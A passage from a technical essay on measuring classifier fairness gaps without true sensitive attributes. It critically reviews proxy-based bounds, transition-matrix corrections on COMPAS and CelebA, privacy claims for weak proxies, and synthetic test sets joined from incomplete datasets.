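This condition means that the mislabeled patients could all be among those the classifier found, or all among those it missed. For example, 20 of the ill patients labeled as men are women, so the classifier must have found at least 20 of the patients in that group and missed at least 20. It found 200 and missed 50, so the condition holds. If it had missed only 10, the worst case in the table would be impossible. In the version published in 2023, Bharti and colleagues add that bounding the TPR gap alone requires the condition only for ill patients.

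Unlike independence, the condition involves only quantities the auditor can calculate. Bharti and colleagues describe it as mild, but the fewer errors the disease classifier makes, the more accurate the sex predictor must be to meet it.

### Why equalizing the predicted groups is not the safest correction

If a developer has only predicted sexes, running the method of Hardt and colleagues on them may not close the gap between the true sexes. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a similar failure for demographic parity when the model predicts a number. In it, a correction based on guessed groups left the gap between the true groups in place. The paper's method uses the probability of belonging to each group instead of a single guess.

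Bharti and colleagues show that, for equalized odds, the shortcut is usually not the safest choice if the sex predictor makes one kind of mistake more often than the other. If the developer in the example lowers the measured TPR for men to 0.70, the same as for women, the true gap could be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.14. The range is lopsided because correcting the labels moves 20 patients out of the men's group and only 10 into it. The worst case is smallest when the range is centered on zero. This requires a measured TPR of about 0.685 for men and 0.70 for women, and the range is then −0.12 to 0.12.

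Theorem 2 states the condition for a centered range:

r₀t₀/(r₀ − ΔU) − r₁t₁/(r₁ + ΔU) = (ΔU/2) × [1/(r₁ + ΔU) + 1/(r₀ − ΔU)]

If U₀ and U₁ are equal, ΔU is zero and the condition becomes t₀ = t₁, so equalizing the measured rates across the predicted groups is optimal. If U₀ and U₁ differ, equal measured rates are optimal only when both rates are 0.5.

The correction method is the linear program of Hardt and colleagues with predicted groups in place of true ones and different constraints:

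1. Instead of being equal, the new measured rates t₁ and t₀ must satisfy the condition in Theorem 2, once for ill patients and once for healthy ones.
2. They must also satisfy Assumption 1, so that the bounds remain valid.

Anyone who implements this from the paper should take the condition from Theorem 2, because the linear program in both the preprint and the published version has the two signs in front of ΔU on the left-hand side swapped. With the printed signs, the classifier in the example already satisfies the condition for ill patients, even though its worst-case gap is 0.24.

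No correction of this kind can reduce the worst case to zero. Changing the classifier's decisions shifts the range of possible gaps but does not narrow it, because its width depends only on the sex predictor's mistakes and the number of patients in each cell. Writing U for the sex predictor's total error, U₀ + U₁, the best possible guarantee for the TPR gap is at least

2U / P(Y = 1)

In the example this is 2 × 0.03/0.5, or 0.12. The guarantee is much weaker for rare diseases. If 5% of patients are ill and the sex predictor is wrong about only 2% of all patients, we still cannot guarantee a TPR gap below 0.80, because the two datasets don't rule out that most of its mistakes are about ill patients.

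In a simulation with 1,000 artificial classifiers, Bharti and colleagues gave the attribute predictor a total error of about 4%. When the errors were evenly divided, their method and the simple correction produced almost the same results. When all the errors were of one kind, the simple correction made the worst-case FPR gap larger than it was with no correction.

### The CheXpert test

Bharti and colleagues tested the method on real data from CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, with labels for 14 findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs. They trained one network to predict whether an image showed any abnormality and another of the same design to predict the patient's sex. CheXpert records patients' sex, so the researchers could withhold it during the correction and then use it to check the results.

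The sex predictor was wrong on 2.3% of images, with U₁ about 0.015 and U₀ about 0.008. Before any correction, the theorem bounded the TPR gap at about 0.10. The paper's correction lowered the bound to 0.06 but slightly raised the expected loss from errors. Correcting as if the predicted sexes were true gave a looser bound, because one kind of sex-prediction error was almost twice as common as the other.

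A guarantee of 0.06 on the TPR gap is close to the best this sex predictor allows, since the limit above would be 0.046 even if every image were abnormal. The same arithmetic suggests that the guarantee on the FPR gap is much weaker. A TPR guarantee of 0.06 is possible only if at least about three quarters of the images are abnormal. At most about a quarter are then normal, so the FPR guarantee cannot be lower than about 0.2. The worst-case correction reduced the FPR bound more than the simple correction did, but equalized odds requires both gaps to be small, and the evidence here is much stronger for the TPR gap.

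In Bharti and colleagues' results, the simple correction can leave a smaller true gap than their own method. They warn against preferring it for this reason, because a developer without the true sexes could calculate only the bounds, not the true gap.

That works well for a hospital that has to guarantee a limit. For a hospital that mainly wants the actual gap to be small, the worst case may be a poor guide, since it occurs only if the patients whose sex is mislabeled are those who distort the comparison most. Recording the sex and diagnosis of even a modest sample of patients would show whether the mistakes come close to that pattern. This is much easier to do for sex in a hospital than for race in car lending.

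### Proxies for multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Equal error rates are not always the right goal in medicine. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, give the example of breast cancer, which is more common in older women. Forcing a screening model to have the same false positive rate at every age could make it miss more cancers in older women. They therefore extend the use of proxies to two criteria for whether predicted risks are right within each group.

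Let f be the predicted risk, a number between 0 and 1, and let g be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. Groups can overlap, so one might be all women and another black women. A model is multiaccurate to within α if, for every group,

|E[g × (f − Y)]| ≤ α

This limits how much too high or too low the predictions can be on average. Multicalibration is stricter. It calculates the same quantity separately for each group of people with the same predicted risk, then averages the absolute values, so overestimates at some risk levels cannot cancel out underestimates at others.

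If only a proxy ĝ is available, the true violation is at most the violation measured with the proxy plus

min( err, √(MSE × err) )

where err is the share of people for whom ĝ is wrong and MSE is the mean squared error of the predicted risks. The reason is simple for multiaccuracy. Replacing g with ĝ changes E[g × (f − Y)] by E[(g − ĝ) × (f − Y)]. Only mislabeled people contribute to this term, and f − Y is never larger than 1 in size, so the term is at most err. The square root comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and it gives the better limit when the model predicts the outcome more accurately than the proxy predicts the group.

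Here, correcting with predicted groups as if they were true does improve the guarantee. If an adjustment brings every proxy group's violation below the smallest previous one without increasing the mean squared error, the worst-case violation for the true groups cannot rise. Existing multicalibration algorithms are designed to reduce both the proxy groups' violations and the mean squared error.

The researchers tested this on 127,118 CheXpert images, predicting fluid around the lungs and using proxies for sex and race derived from the X-rays. The proxy for women was wrong on 2.7% of images and the proxy for white patients on 9.2%. For a decision tree, the guaranteed limit on the multicalibration violation across 14 groups fell from about 0.42 to 0.13 after adjustment. Two better models started with limits of 0.11 and 0.12, and adjusting them made almost no difference. Their violations for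 the proxy groups were only about 0.03 before adjustment, so most of the remaining limit came from the proxies' errors.

These limits are less reassuring for small groups. The definition does not divide by the size of the group, so a group's violation can never exceed its share of the patients. If a group makes up a tenth of patients, its violation cannot exceed 0.10 under any model, so a limit of 0.13 is uninformative. The formula also gives a separate limit for each group, which is more useful. For black women, the proxy's mistakes add only 0.020 to the measured violation, though even this could be large relative to the size of the group. Multicalibration is also not a substitute for equalized odds. The two usually conflict when base rates differ, just as ordinary calibration and equalized odds do.

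The proxy itself can also be trained for multiaccuracy. In *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022) train a proxy that outputs a number instead of a label, and require it to be right on average among the people whom a later classifier will misjudge. Suppose half of all patients are women but only 40% of the misdiagnosed ones are. A proxy that averages 0.5 over all patients and 0.4 over the misdiagnosed ones gives the correct error rate for women, even if it cannot identify which patients are women. Such proxies can therefore work when the attribute is hard to predict.

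The later classifier is unknown when the proxy is trained, so Diana and colleagues impose the requirement for every classifier in a broad class. If the group error rates computed with the proxy are within α of the true ones, a developer who equalizes the proxy-based rates gets true rates within 2α of each other. The main results concern overall error rates, and an appendix extends them to false positive and false negative rates. The developer doesn't need to know anyone's sex or race, but whoever trains the proxy needs to know people's groups. The trainer also needs either the same people's outcomes for a sample of similar prediction tasks or an assumption that the outcomes follow a rule from a limited class.

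## Correcting the estimate with three weak predictors: the COMPAS data

An auditor can recover the true gap by dividing the shrunken one by a factor that depends on how often the group predictor is wrong. Measuring that error rate normally requires some people whose true group is on record. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, estimate the error rates without true labels, from how often three predictors agree. They also argue that the predictors should be inaccurate, since a poor guess at someone's race reveals less about that person. Their main test uses the COMPAS data.

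### Where the COMPAS data come from

Defendants booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, answered a questionnaire, and the COMPAS software turned the answers into risk scores from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014, kept the people scored before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to later court and jail records. The error rates cover 7,214 people. The true outcome Y is a new arrest within two years, a score above 4 counts as a positive prediction, and race is as recorded by the sheriff's office.

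Among defendants who were arrested again, COMPAS had given a higher-risk score to 72% of black defendants and 52% of white defendants. Among those with no new arrest, the figures were 45% and 23%. The TPR gap was 0.20 and the FPR gap was 0.21.

Researchers have used these data as a benchmark ever since, despite known faults. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica misapplied the two-year cutoff, keeping some rearrested people in the data after less than two years of follow-up. This inflates the rearrest rate, but it should matter less for error rates, which are calculated separately for people who were and weren't rearrested. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out that officers often record race inconsistently, except for people they record as black. According to *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020), if black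 and white defendants reoffend equally often, the gaps in error rates may be even larger for reoffending than for rearrest.

These faults are serious for conclusions about courts but matter less here, because the researchers are testing whether a method can recover the racial gap in the records after they hide the race column.

### What the name predictors got wrong

Zhu and colleagues trained six classifiers to predict rearrest, with accuracies of 66% to 70%, and also examined the COMPAS score. They compared black defendants with everyone else. They guessed race using three ready-made models from *Predicting Race and Ethnicity From the Sequence of Characters in a Name* (Sood and Laohaprapanon, 2018). These models had an average accuracy of 68.85% in a population that is about half black.

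In the paper's opening example, these guesses gave a gap of 0.02 when the true gap was above 0.10, so an auditor relying on them would have passed an unfair classifier. They also made a random forest look fairer than a decision tree when the reverse was true.

The full results are less extreme. The paper's equalized odds measure is the average of the absolute TPR and FPR gaps. Across the seven classifiers, the guesses gave averages from 0.095 to 0.128, while the true averages ranged from 0.168 to 0.222. For the COMPAS score, the measured TPR gap was 0.132 instead of 0.259, and the FPR gap, derived from the published figures, was 0.123 instead of 0.185. The measured averages rank the forest and the tree correctly this time, but they misrank a support vector machine (SVM), which has the second-largest true average and the second-smallest measured one.

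### Undoing the mislabeling with a transition matrix

A transition matrix records how often each true group receives each proxy label. Its rows are the true groups, its columns are the labels, and each row adds up to 1. If 30% of the people in each of two groups get the wrong label, the matrix T is

| | Labeled group 1 | Labeled group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Truly group 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Truly group 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

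Suppose each group has 1,000 people who were later rearrested, and a classifier flagged 700 of them in group 1 and 500 in group 2. The TPRs are 0.70 and 0.50, a gap of 0.20. Of the flagged people, 0.7 × 700 + 0.3 × 500 = 640 are labeled "group 1", and the other 560 are labeled "group 2". Each label still applies to 1,000 people, so the measured TPRs are 0.64 and 0.56, a gap of 0.08.

Inverting the matrix reverses the mixing:

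flagged in group 1 = (0.7 × 640 − 0.3 × 560)/0.4 = 700

flagged in group 2 = (0.7 × 560 − 0.3 × 640)/0.4 = 500

In this balanced case, the correction amounts to dividing the measured gap by 0.4, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. This also multiplies the sampling error by 2.5. The 95% margin on the measured gap is about ±0.04, so the corrected estimate is 0.20 ± 0.11. Restoring the original margin would take 6.25 times as many people.

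The appendix of the paper gives the general form for equalized odds. For each decision k and each true outcome y,

true rates = (Tᵀ Λₚ)⁻¹ Λₚ̃ × measured rates

The vector p holds each group's true share of the people with outcome y, and p̃ holds each label's share of them. Λₚ and Λₚ̃ are diagonal matrices of those shares. Multiplying by Λₚ̃ turns the measured rates into shares of people, the inverse of Tᵀ moves mislabeled people back to their own groups, and the inverse of Λₚ turns the result back into rates. The same formula works for more than two groups, with larger matrices.

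As with the smile detector, a group predictor's error rates can depend on the decision and the outcome, so strictly each combination needs its own matrix T. For yes-or-no decisions, this means four matrices. Zhu and colleagues also try a shortcut: they estimate one matrix from all the data and use it for all four combinations.

### How agreement reveals error rates

None of this helps without T, and nobody in this setting knows anyone's true group. The method for finding it comes from Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*:

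1. Run three predictors on everyone.
2. Count how often one given predictor, a given pair, and all three assign the label "group 1".
3. Find the group share and the two error rates that would produce those counts.

There are three unknowns (group 1's share, its error rate and group 2's error rate), so two predictors are too few. The table shows two situations that we can distinguish only with the third predictor.

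| | Equal groups, 30% of each mislabeled | Group 1 is 20% of people; 10% of it and 40% of group 2 mislabeled |
|---|---|---|
| One predictor says group 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Two both say group 1 | 29% | 29% |
| All three say group 1 | 18.5% | 19.7% |

A measured gap of 0.08 corrects to 0.20 in the first situation and 0.25 in the second, but the choice between them depends on a difference of 1.2 percentage points. The 95% margin of error on the 18.5% is about 0.9 points with 7,214 people. It rises to about 1.8 points with a quarter of them, which is roughly how many people each of four separate matrices would be estimated from.

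The counts also fit a second solution, in which the two groups are swapped and every predictor is usually wrong. Zhu and colleagues exclude it by requiring predictors to do better than chance, meaning that the two error rates add up to less than 1. Weak predictors suffice in the sense that they only have to meet this mild condition.

### Three models reading one name

The demanding condition is that the three predictors' errors must be independent among people of the same true group. The predictors must also have the same error rates.

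Name models are unlikely to satisfy this. Sood and Laohaprapanon explain that black Americans' surnames are hard to distinguish from those of white Americans. Their surname model trained on Florida voters identified only 21% of black voters, and versions trained on census surnames 7% to 9%. All of these models will probably mislabel a black man called Smith, for the same reason. Adding first names raised the Florida figure to 43%, but a full-name model still uses the same surname as the others.

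The method estimates accuracy from agreement, so it underestimates the error rate when the predictors make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, three copies of one predictor always agree, so the estimated error rate is zero and the gap stays uncorrected. In a less extreme case, the error rate is still 30% in two equal groups, but the three predictors always give the same label to half the people in each group and err independently on the rest. The method then estimates an error rate of 12% and corrects the gap from 0.08 to 0.105 instead of 0.20.

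Zhu and colleagues suggest a chi-squared test on the predictions as a rough check of independence. I don't think this can work as described. The predictors need to be independent among people of the same true group, which is unknown, and any two useful predictors will be correlated across the whole population because both depend on group. In the table above, two predictors with fully independent errors both predict group 1 for 29% of people, compared with the 25% expected if their predictions were independent.

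*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) explains that methods of this kind recover error rates relative to some hidden class, and that treating this class as the true label is an assumption the outputs cannot test. For example, three surname models might agree closely on who has a surname common among black Americans. Their error rates relative to that class would be low, but an auditor could learn little from them about the models' error rates for race.

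### Results on COMPAS

The table gives the average of the TPR and FPR gaps for each classifier.

| Classifier | True | Uncorrected | One matrix | Four matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS score | 0.222 | 0.128 | 0.196 | 0.180 |
| SVM | 0.214 | 0.099 | 0.144 | 0.112 |
| Decision tree | 0.201 | 0.109 | 0.155 | 0.115 |
| Boosting | 0.201 | 0.109 | 0.155 | 0.103 |
| Random forest | 0.195 | 0.106 | 0.159 | 0.109 |
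| Neural network | 0.191 | 0.108 | 0.154 | 0.109 |
| Logistic regression | 0.168 | 0.095 | 0.132 | 0.114 |

Correcting with one matrix reduces the error from 42–54% of the true value to 12–32%, without using anyone's actual race. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues also tested the weighted estimator of Chen and colleagues, which was off by 60–70%.

All seven corrected values are still too low, as would be expected if the name models share mistakes. The correction also doesn't fix the ranking, because applying the same matrix to every classifier enlarges all the gaps by similar amounts. The SVM still has the second-smallest estimate. An auditor could use these figures to judge roughly how large the gaps are, but not to choose between the classifiers.

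Correcting with four matrices worked much less well, with errors of 19–49%, and for boosting the corrected estimate was further from the truth than the uncorrected one. Zhu and colleagues suspect that their conditions on the predictors fail within the smaller subsets, and note that inverting a badly estimated matrix magnifies its errors.

The single matrix succeeds, but it relies on an assumption that Zhu and colleagues present their method as avoiding, and they play this down. The assumption is that, given the true group and outcome, the proxy label is unrelated to the classifier's decision. The method avoids it when it uses four matrices, but not when it uses a single matrix for all decisions and outcomes. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the assumption for predictors that also use addresses. In linked voter and insurance records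 from North Carolina, the errors of one such predictor varied with the racial makeup and wealth of the neighbourhood. If a classifier's decisions also vary with neighbourhood, one matrix cannot describe the errors for everyone.

### Results on CelebA

The second test uses the CelebA photographs and a smile detector that is 90.75% accurate, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Zhu and colleagues had only one gender classifier, which was 92.55% accurate. They weakened it by flipping some of its labels at random, and simulated the other two predictors by using the labels of each photograph's two nearest neighbours, the images most similar to it according to a face-recognition model. This works if neighbours show people of the same gender. *Beyond Images* (2022) warns that neighbours may often have different hidden labels when the features are of lower quality, as they can be outside image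 data.

The table shows errors in the average of the two gaps, as a percentage of its true value. FaceNet512 is the face-recognition model in the paper's main results. The last two columns are medians over all six face-recognition models in the appendix.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy | Uncorrected | FaceNet512, one matrix | FaceNet512, four | Median, one matrix | Median, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
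| None | 92.6% | 4.1 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 20% of one gender | 82.4% | 25.1 | 6.4 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 20% of both | 75.5% | 44.7 | 11.3 | 9.0 | 10.4 | 13.6 |
| 40% of one, 20% of the other | 65.4% | 62.9 | 11.1 | 19.2 | 8.4 | 22.0 |
| 40% of both | 58.5% | 79.3 | 24.5 | 8.0 | 23.0 | 117.2 |

With FaceNet512, four matrices do better than one in three of the four rows with flipped labels, the reverse of the COMPAS result. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to how they weakened the predictors. Random flips are independent by construction, so the equations hold within each subset, whereas the name models' mistakes are not independent. They therefore recommend four matrices when the predictors err independently and one otherwise.

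The results in the appendix do not support this. Across all six face-recognition models, one matrix gave the smaller error in 16 of the 24 tests with flipped labels, although the flips were random every time. The amount of noise seems to be a better guide. With no flips, four matrices gave the smaller error for all six models, possibly because the classifier's mistakes depend on whether a face is smiling, which a single matrix cannot capture. Random flips affect everyone alike, so they make the four true matrices more similar and leave less to gain from estimating them separately. More flips also make the correction divide by a smaller number, which magnifies any error in a matrix. With 40% of labels flipped, four matrices did worse than no correction in four of the six tests, while one matrix always did better than no correction.

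A small error in the average can also hide a larger one in a single rate. With 20% of both genders' labels flipped, the FaceNet512 estimate from four matrices was off by 9% for the average but by 28% for the TPR gap.

### Do weak predictors protect privacy?

Zhu and colleagues support their privacy argument with a version of differential privacy that covers only the sensitive attribute. If a true member of a group gets that group's label with probability at most 1 − ε₀, and a non-member gets it with probability at least ε₁, then the privacy setting is

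ε = ln((1 − ε₀)/ε₁)

Flipping 40% of labels gives a privacy parameter of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Seeing a person's flipped or unflipped label can therefore change the odds that they belong to a given group by a factor of at most 1.5.

This guarantee comes entirely from the random flips, and inaccuracy on average does not provide it. The formula holds only if the limits apply to every individual. A name model with no added noise always gives the same name the same label, so it is certain to be right for some people, and no finite ε applies. The COMPAS experiment added no noise, so the differential privacy guarantee does not cover its predictors, even though they were weak.

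Using three predictors also weakens the protection. If an auditor stores three separately flipped labels for each person, each label can shift the odds by a factor of 1.5, and all three together by a factor of 3.4. The correction method also provides what the auditor needs to combine the labels. *FUSE* (2026) shows how to calculate the probability of a hidden label from any three predictions once their error rates are known. With independent error rates of 30% and equal groups, all three predictors agree for 37% of people, and the label they agree on is right 93% of the time.

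Flipping labels also does not protect people from whoever holds the names or photographs. On CelebA, Zhu and colleagues ran a classifier that was 92.55% accurate and then degraded its output. An organization that wanted the accurate labels could skip the second step.

The argument is more persuasive about leaks. If an outsider obtained only the table of labels, a column with 40% of its entries flipped would reveal little about anyone. But the equations need only the count of each combination of labels, decision and outcome, so an auditor can keep those totals and delete the individual labels, as with the lending bounds. This gives much of the same protection without making the estimate worse.

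### Training with uncertain groups, and adding a few true labels

Someone who wants a fairer classifier may not need an accurate measurement. Zhu and colleagues trained smile detectors on CelebA under a demographic parity constraint. The remaining parity gap was 0.058 with uncorrected noisy labels, between 0.015 and 0.045 with the correction (depending on the face-recognition model), and 0.021 with true labels. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) tested six existing fairness methods with inferred groups and no correction. When the inference was reasonably accurate, the results were fairer than those of the best ordinary classifier, at a similar balanced accuracy. The method least sensitive to the accuracy of the inference adjusts the features so that their distributions match across groups.

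The most useful recent improvement in measurement is to use some true labels. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) studies the same kind of problem, with repeated judgments by language models in place of group predictors, and allows for correlation between the judgments. In one simulation, the chance of a positive judgment differed by only 0.20 between the two true classes, the same separation as when 40% of the labels in each group are wrong. Without true labels, the paper's model overestimated a class share of 0.30 by 0.21. With true labels for 10% of the items, it was approximately unbiased and its intervals had the right coverage.

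For an audit like the one on COMPAS, that would mean learning the race of about 700 defendants. The auditor could then compare the three predictors' mistakes within each true group to see directly whether the predictors tend to be wrong about the same people.

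## Building a synthetic test set from two incomplete datasets

Proxy methods guess the group of real people. An auditor can instead generate a test set of synthetic people, each with a complete record of features, true outcome and group, and count the classifier's errors in each group. But a generator normally needs complete records to learn how group relates to the other columns, and an auditor who had such records could test the classifier on them directly. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid the need for complete records by combining two datasets that each contain part of the information.

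### Synthetic test data for small groups

Researchers first used synthetic test data for an easier problem, in which the real test set records everyone's group but includes very few people from some groups. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues, 2023) proposed 3S Testing, which trains a generator on the real test set, generates as many records as needed for each small group, and measures the classifier's accuracy on them. The main experiments used CTGAN as the generator.

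Synthetic data can help even though the generator learns only from people already in the test set, because the generator can use the other groups to learn about a small one. If income depends on education and working hours in much the same way for everyone, the generator can learn this relationship from the whole test set and apply it to a group with only a few members. For groups defined by two characteristics, such as young women, the average error of the accuracy estimates was 11.9 with synthetic data and 20.3 with the real test data alone.

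This borrowing can hide a gap between groups in a fairness audit, because a generator that fills in a small group from larger ones may make the groups look more alike than they are. Van Breugel and colleagues suggest training several generators from different random starting points and reporting how much the resulting estimates vary. They also warn that the method may not work well when a group has only a handful of real records or already has many.

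Later work on medical images shows a similar pattern. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* used synthetic chest X-rays to estimate a classifier's AUC for combinations of age, sex and race. For the nine rarest combinations, the average error was 0.023 with synthetic images and 0.074 with a small real test set. For the nine most common, the error was lower with real images, at 0.010 compared with 0.038. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, found the same reversal with lung scans. Their evidence is weaker because about 72% of the pool they drew the real reference images from had also been used to train the generator.

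Error rates seem harder to estimate this way than AUC. In the X-ray experiment, the overall AUC estimated from synthetic images was within 0.010 of its real value, but the estimated underdiagnosis rate (the share of images with disease that the classifier marks as normal) was off by 0.097. This estimation error would cancel out of the difference between groups if it were the same in every group, but that isn't guaranteed.

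*Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on how far a classifier's error on synthetic data can be from its true error. The limits depend on how differently the classifier performs on real and generated records that resemble each other. An auditor can estimate this difference from a few real labeled records, but can't estimate it separately for each group if none of those records includes group membership.

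### Three ways to join the datasets

In Ramineni and colleagues' main example, a bank has each customer's savings, occupation and loan outcome, and a census has people's occupation and race. The bank's classifier uses savings and occupation to decide who gets a loan. No record contains both savings and race. The researchers call the problem "ill-posed" because many joint distributions of the four variables are consistent with both datasets. Generating synthetic data therefore requires an assumption to select one distribution, and the researchers try three methods.

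The first, independence given overlap, uses the formula

p(occupation) × p(savings, outcome | occupation) × p(race | occupation)

To generate a person, the procedure first draws an occupation, with probability equal to the average of that occupation's shares in the two datasets. It then draws savings and a loan outcome from the bank's records for that occupation, and a race from the census figures for the same occupation.

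Marginal preservation keeps one dataset's distribution intact and adds the missing column from the other:

p(savings, outcome, occupation) × p(race | occupation)

Each synthetic row is a copy of a real customer's row, with an added race drawn at random from the racial mix of that customer's occupation. An outside auditor who received the dataset would therefore see real customers' savings and loan histories, even though the data is called synthetic.

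The latent class model, which Ramineni and colleagues call latent naïve Bayes, supposes that everyone belongs to one of several hidden classes, and that all four variables are independent within a class:

Σ_z p(z) × p(savings | z) × p(outcome | z) × p(occupation | z) × p(race | z)

The sum runs over the classes z. An algorithm called expectation-maximization (EM) fits the model:

1. Guess the size of each class and how common each value of each variable is within it.
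2. For every record in both datasets, use the columns it contains to calculate the probability that the person belongs to each class.
3. Re-estimate the guesses from step 1, counting each record towards each class in proportion to those probabilities. Bank records provide information about savings and outcomes, census records about race, and both about occupation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

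Independence given overlap and marginal preservation differ only in the mix of occupations in the synthetic data. Both assume that within an occupation, race is unrelated to savings and to loan outcomes. They can therefore reproduce only gaps that arise because racial groups work in different occupations. An auditor could calculate such gaps without generating any data, using the weighted estimator of Chen and colleagues with occupation as the proxy for race. As the synthetic dataset grows, the gaps measured with marginal preservation approach that estimator's result.

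Survey statisticians have long combined datasets this way, a method they call statistical matching. According to *Statistical Matching using Fractional Imputation* (2015), they rely heavily on the same independence assumption.

Whichever method produces the records, the auditor runs the bank's classifier on each synthetic person's savings and occupation. The auditor then compares the predictions with the generated loan outcomes to calculate each racial group's TPR and FPR, and the gap between groups in each rate.

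### Results on Adult, COMPAS and German credit

To check the method, Ramineni and colleagues simulated incomplete data using three complete datasets. They set aside 30% of each as a real test set, then divided the columns of the remaining records into an "internal" dataset, like the bank's, and an "external" one with the sensitive attributes, leaving one column in both. They tried two choices of shared column for each dataset, such as marital status for Adult and housing for German credit. With three joining methods, this produced 18 synthetic test sets. The classifier was a decision tree trained on the internal columns.

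The table shows how much the gaps measured on synthetic data differed from those on the real test set. "Average odds" is the signed average of the TPR and FPR gaps. The ranges cover the six synthetic sets for each dataset. Ramineni and colleagues also tested CTGAN, which was trained on the complete records, and a generator that treats all columns as independent.

| Dataset and attribute | Average odds, six sets | Average odds, CTGAN | Average odds, independent columns | TPR gap, six sets | TPR gap, CTGAN | TPR gap, independent columns |
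|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 0.003–0.013 | 0.027 | 0.021 | 0.005–0.022 | 0.053 | 0.023 |
| Adult, sex | 0.010–0.069 | 0.013 | 0.070 | 0.030–0.148 | 0.055 | 0.071 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.000–0.039 | 0.065 | 0.134 | 0.016–0.063 | 0.097 | 0.146 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.009–0.040 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.010–0.054 | 0.135 | 0.012 |
| German credit, sex | 0.005–0.048 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.045–0.071 | 0.048 | 0.056 |
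| German credit, age | 0.106–0.150 | 0.140 | 0.139 | 0.048–0.085 | 0.066 | 0.062 |

For race and sex, the average odds difference on the best synthetic set in each row was within 0.010 of the value on real data. For age, the best set was off by 0.106. Ramineni and colleagues conclude that fairness measures from their synthetic data closely match those from real data.

The best cases make the method look more reliable than it is, because only someone who already knows the real answer can tell which of the six sets is best. For sex in the Adult data, an auditor's estimate could have been off by 0.010 or by 0.069, depending on which method and shared column they chose.

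The generator with independent columns, like Xu and Zhang's naive generator, in effect assigns groups at random, so its records show no gap except by chance. Its error is therefore a rough guide to the size of the real gap. For race in COMPAS, the real average odds difference was about 0.13 and the synthetic sets came within 0.04 of it, which is a good result. For age in German credit, the real difference was about 0.14 and the errors were almost as large or larger, probably because the synthetic sets missed most of it. For sex in the same dataset, the generator with independent columns had a smaller error than five of the six synthetic sets. The German test set has only 300 people, about 57 of them aged 25 or under, so the real values are also uncertain.

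An average odds error near zero can also hide larger errors in the two gaps, because the signed average lets them cancel. The 0.000 for race in COMPAS comes from marginal preservation with the COMPAS risk score as the shared column. That synthetic set had a TPR gap that was off by 0.037, so its FPR gap must have been off by about the same amount in the opposite direction. (The paper's main text credits the result to the separate score for violent crime, but its appendix gives an error of 0.039 for that version.)

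Some of the differences between methods are only sampling noise. The internal and external datasets contain the same people, so the shared column has the same distribution in both. The "independence given overlap" and "marginal preservation" methods therefore define the same joint distribution. Yet with the risk score as the shared column, their average odds errors for sex in COMPAS were 0.040 and 0.029. If two samples from the same distribution can give errors that differ by 0.011, errors of 0.000 and 0.010 are hard to tell apart.

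The decision tree also appears to have been trained on the same records used to make the synthetic data. Marginal preservation copies those records, so the tree would have been tested on cases it had already seen, which usually makes error rates look too low. The researchers used separate records for training in their next paper.

Of the 36 average odds errors from the six rows, 23 are smaller than CTGAN's, a less one-sided result than the best cases suggest. CTGAN did much worse on COMPAS, but it beat five of the six synthetic sets for sex in both Adult and German credit. Ramineni and colleagues ran it with its default settings, so a tuned version might do better. Even so, a simple method with no complete records often matched a neural network that had them.

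High realism scores are weak evidence that the gaps are right. In the synthetic German credit data, the column distributions differed from the real ones by an average total variation distance of only 0.034, but the gaps by age were badly wrong. Most realism scores are computed on one or two columns at a time, and many pairs of columns come from the same original dataset, so the generator can copy their relation directly. But the gaps depend on relations between columns that never appeared together in the same dataset.

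The success with COMPAS may also be hard to repeat outside an experiment. The shared column was a COMPAS score, which is closely related to both race and the tree's predictions, but no census records COMPAS scores. An auditor limited to census columns, such as housing or marital status, would be in a situation closer to the German credit and Adult tests.

### When savings differ within an occupation

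A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose 200 people in one occupation apply for a loan, and according to the census, half the people in that occupation belong to group A and half to group B. The bank knows that 100 of the applicants would repay. Of these qualified applicants, 50 have high savings, as do 20 of the 100 unqualified ones. The classifier approves exactly the people with high savings. The table shows two ways race and savings could be related.

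| | Bank's total | A, if independent | B, if independent | A, if all high savers are A | B, if all high savers are A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, approved | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| Qualified, rejected | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Unqualified, approved | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 80 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| TPR | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| FPR | | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |

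Both versions match the bank's totals and the census's even split. If savings are independent of race within the occupation, the classifier satisfies equalized odds. If all the high savers belong to group A, it approves every qualified member of that group and no qualified member of the other group. A synthetic test set built on the independence assumption would show no gap in either case.

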